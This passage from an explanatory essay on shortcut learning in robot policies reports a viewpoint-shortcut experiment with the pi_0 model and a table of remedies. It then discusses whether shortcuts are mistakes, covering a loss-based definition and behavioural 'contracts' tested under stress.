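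They also fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on a real arm that handled one object in view of one camera and another in view of a second. When they swapped the pairings, the policy often ignored the instruction. The table shows two remedies. The shortcut score is a human rating of how far the policy performed the wrong task because of the viewpoint.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
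|---|---|---|
| Each object from its own viewpoint | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object worked, even though the original two still appeared from only one viewpoint each, because it broke the rule that a viewpoint determines the task. This suggests that a network in the corridor might learn to use its sensor from some runs with slipping wheels, but would not learn to do so from more clean runs in more buildings.

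The experiments were small, and Xing and colleagues did not test their remedies on the full collection or identify which shortcuts policies trained on it use. They note that the developers of $\pi_{0.5}$ and Gemini Robotics largely avoided the collection and instead used data in which they fixed some factors and varied others. That fits their explanation, but the newer policies also differ in many other ways.

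### Whether a shortcut is a mistake

One objection to the idea of shortcut learning is that a shortcut exists only relative to a rule someone intended. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A network with a gain of zero is optimal for exact moves, so it has made no mistake about its training data. On this view, the fault lies with the engineer who chose the data.

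The objection is strong for structural failures, where the intended rule would have had a higher training error. It is weaker for underspecification, where the intended rule would not have raised the training error, although training still doesn't single out the rule the engineer wanted. It fails for incomplete learning, where the network falls short on its training loss regardless of what anyone intended. For example, if the wheels slip in training and the camera shows it, a network that ignores the camera has a higher loss than it could have reached by using it.

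Even for structural failures, the intention doesn't have to stay in the engineer's head. Wen and colleagues define a shortcut using two sets of conditions, training and out-of-distribution. With $L$ for the loss, a shortcut $\theta_s$ satisfies

$$L_{\text{in}}(\theta_s) \approx L_{\text{in}}(\theta^*), \qquad L_{\text{out}}(\theta_s) \gg L_{\text{out}}(\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the solution with the lowest loss over both sets. Once someone has chosen the out-of-distribution conditions, whether a network meets the definition is a question of measurement. The definition also excludes hopeless cases. If someone covers the robot's only sensor, no rule can detect a failed move, so a network that misses it has not taken a shortcut.

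D'Amour and colleagues call an explicit statement of how a model should behave a "contract", which a stress test can prove false. A contract for the corridor could require a typical error below half a metre after 1,000 moves, with execution noise of 10 centimetres and sensor noise of one metre. Of the three corridor rules, only the well-tuned filter would pass. For a robot on rails, the contract could specify exact moves, and action-only tracking would pass too.

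The contract has to be written before the test, because an engineer who writes it after an accident can make any failure look like a shortcut. No contract can list every condition a robot will meet, so a network that passes may still depend on something nobody thought to vary, just as the rats relied on the smell of the paint until someone controlled for it.
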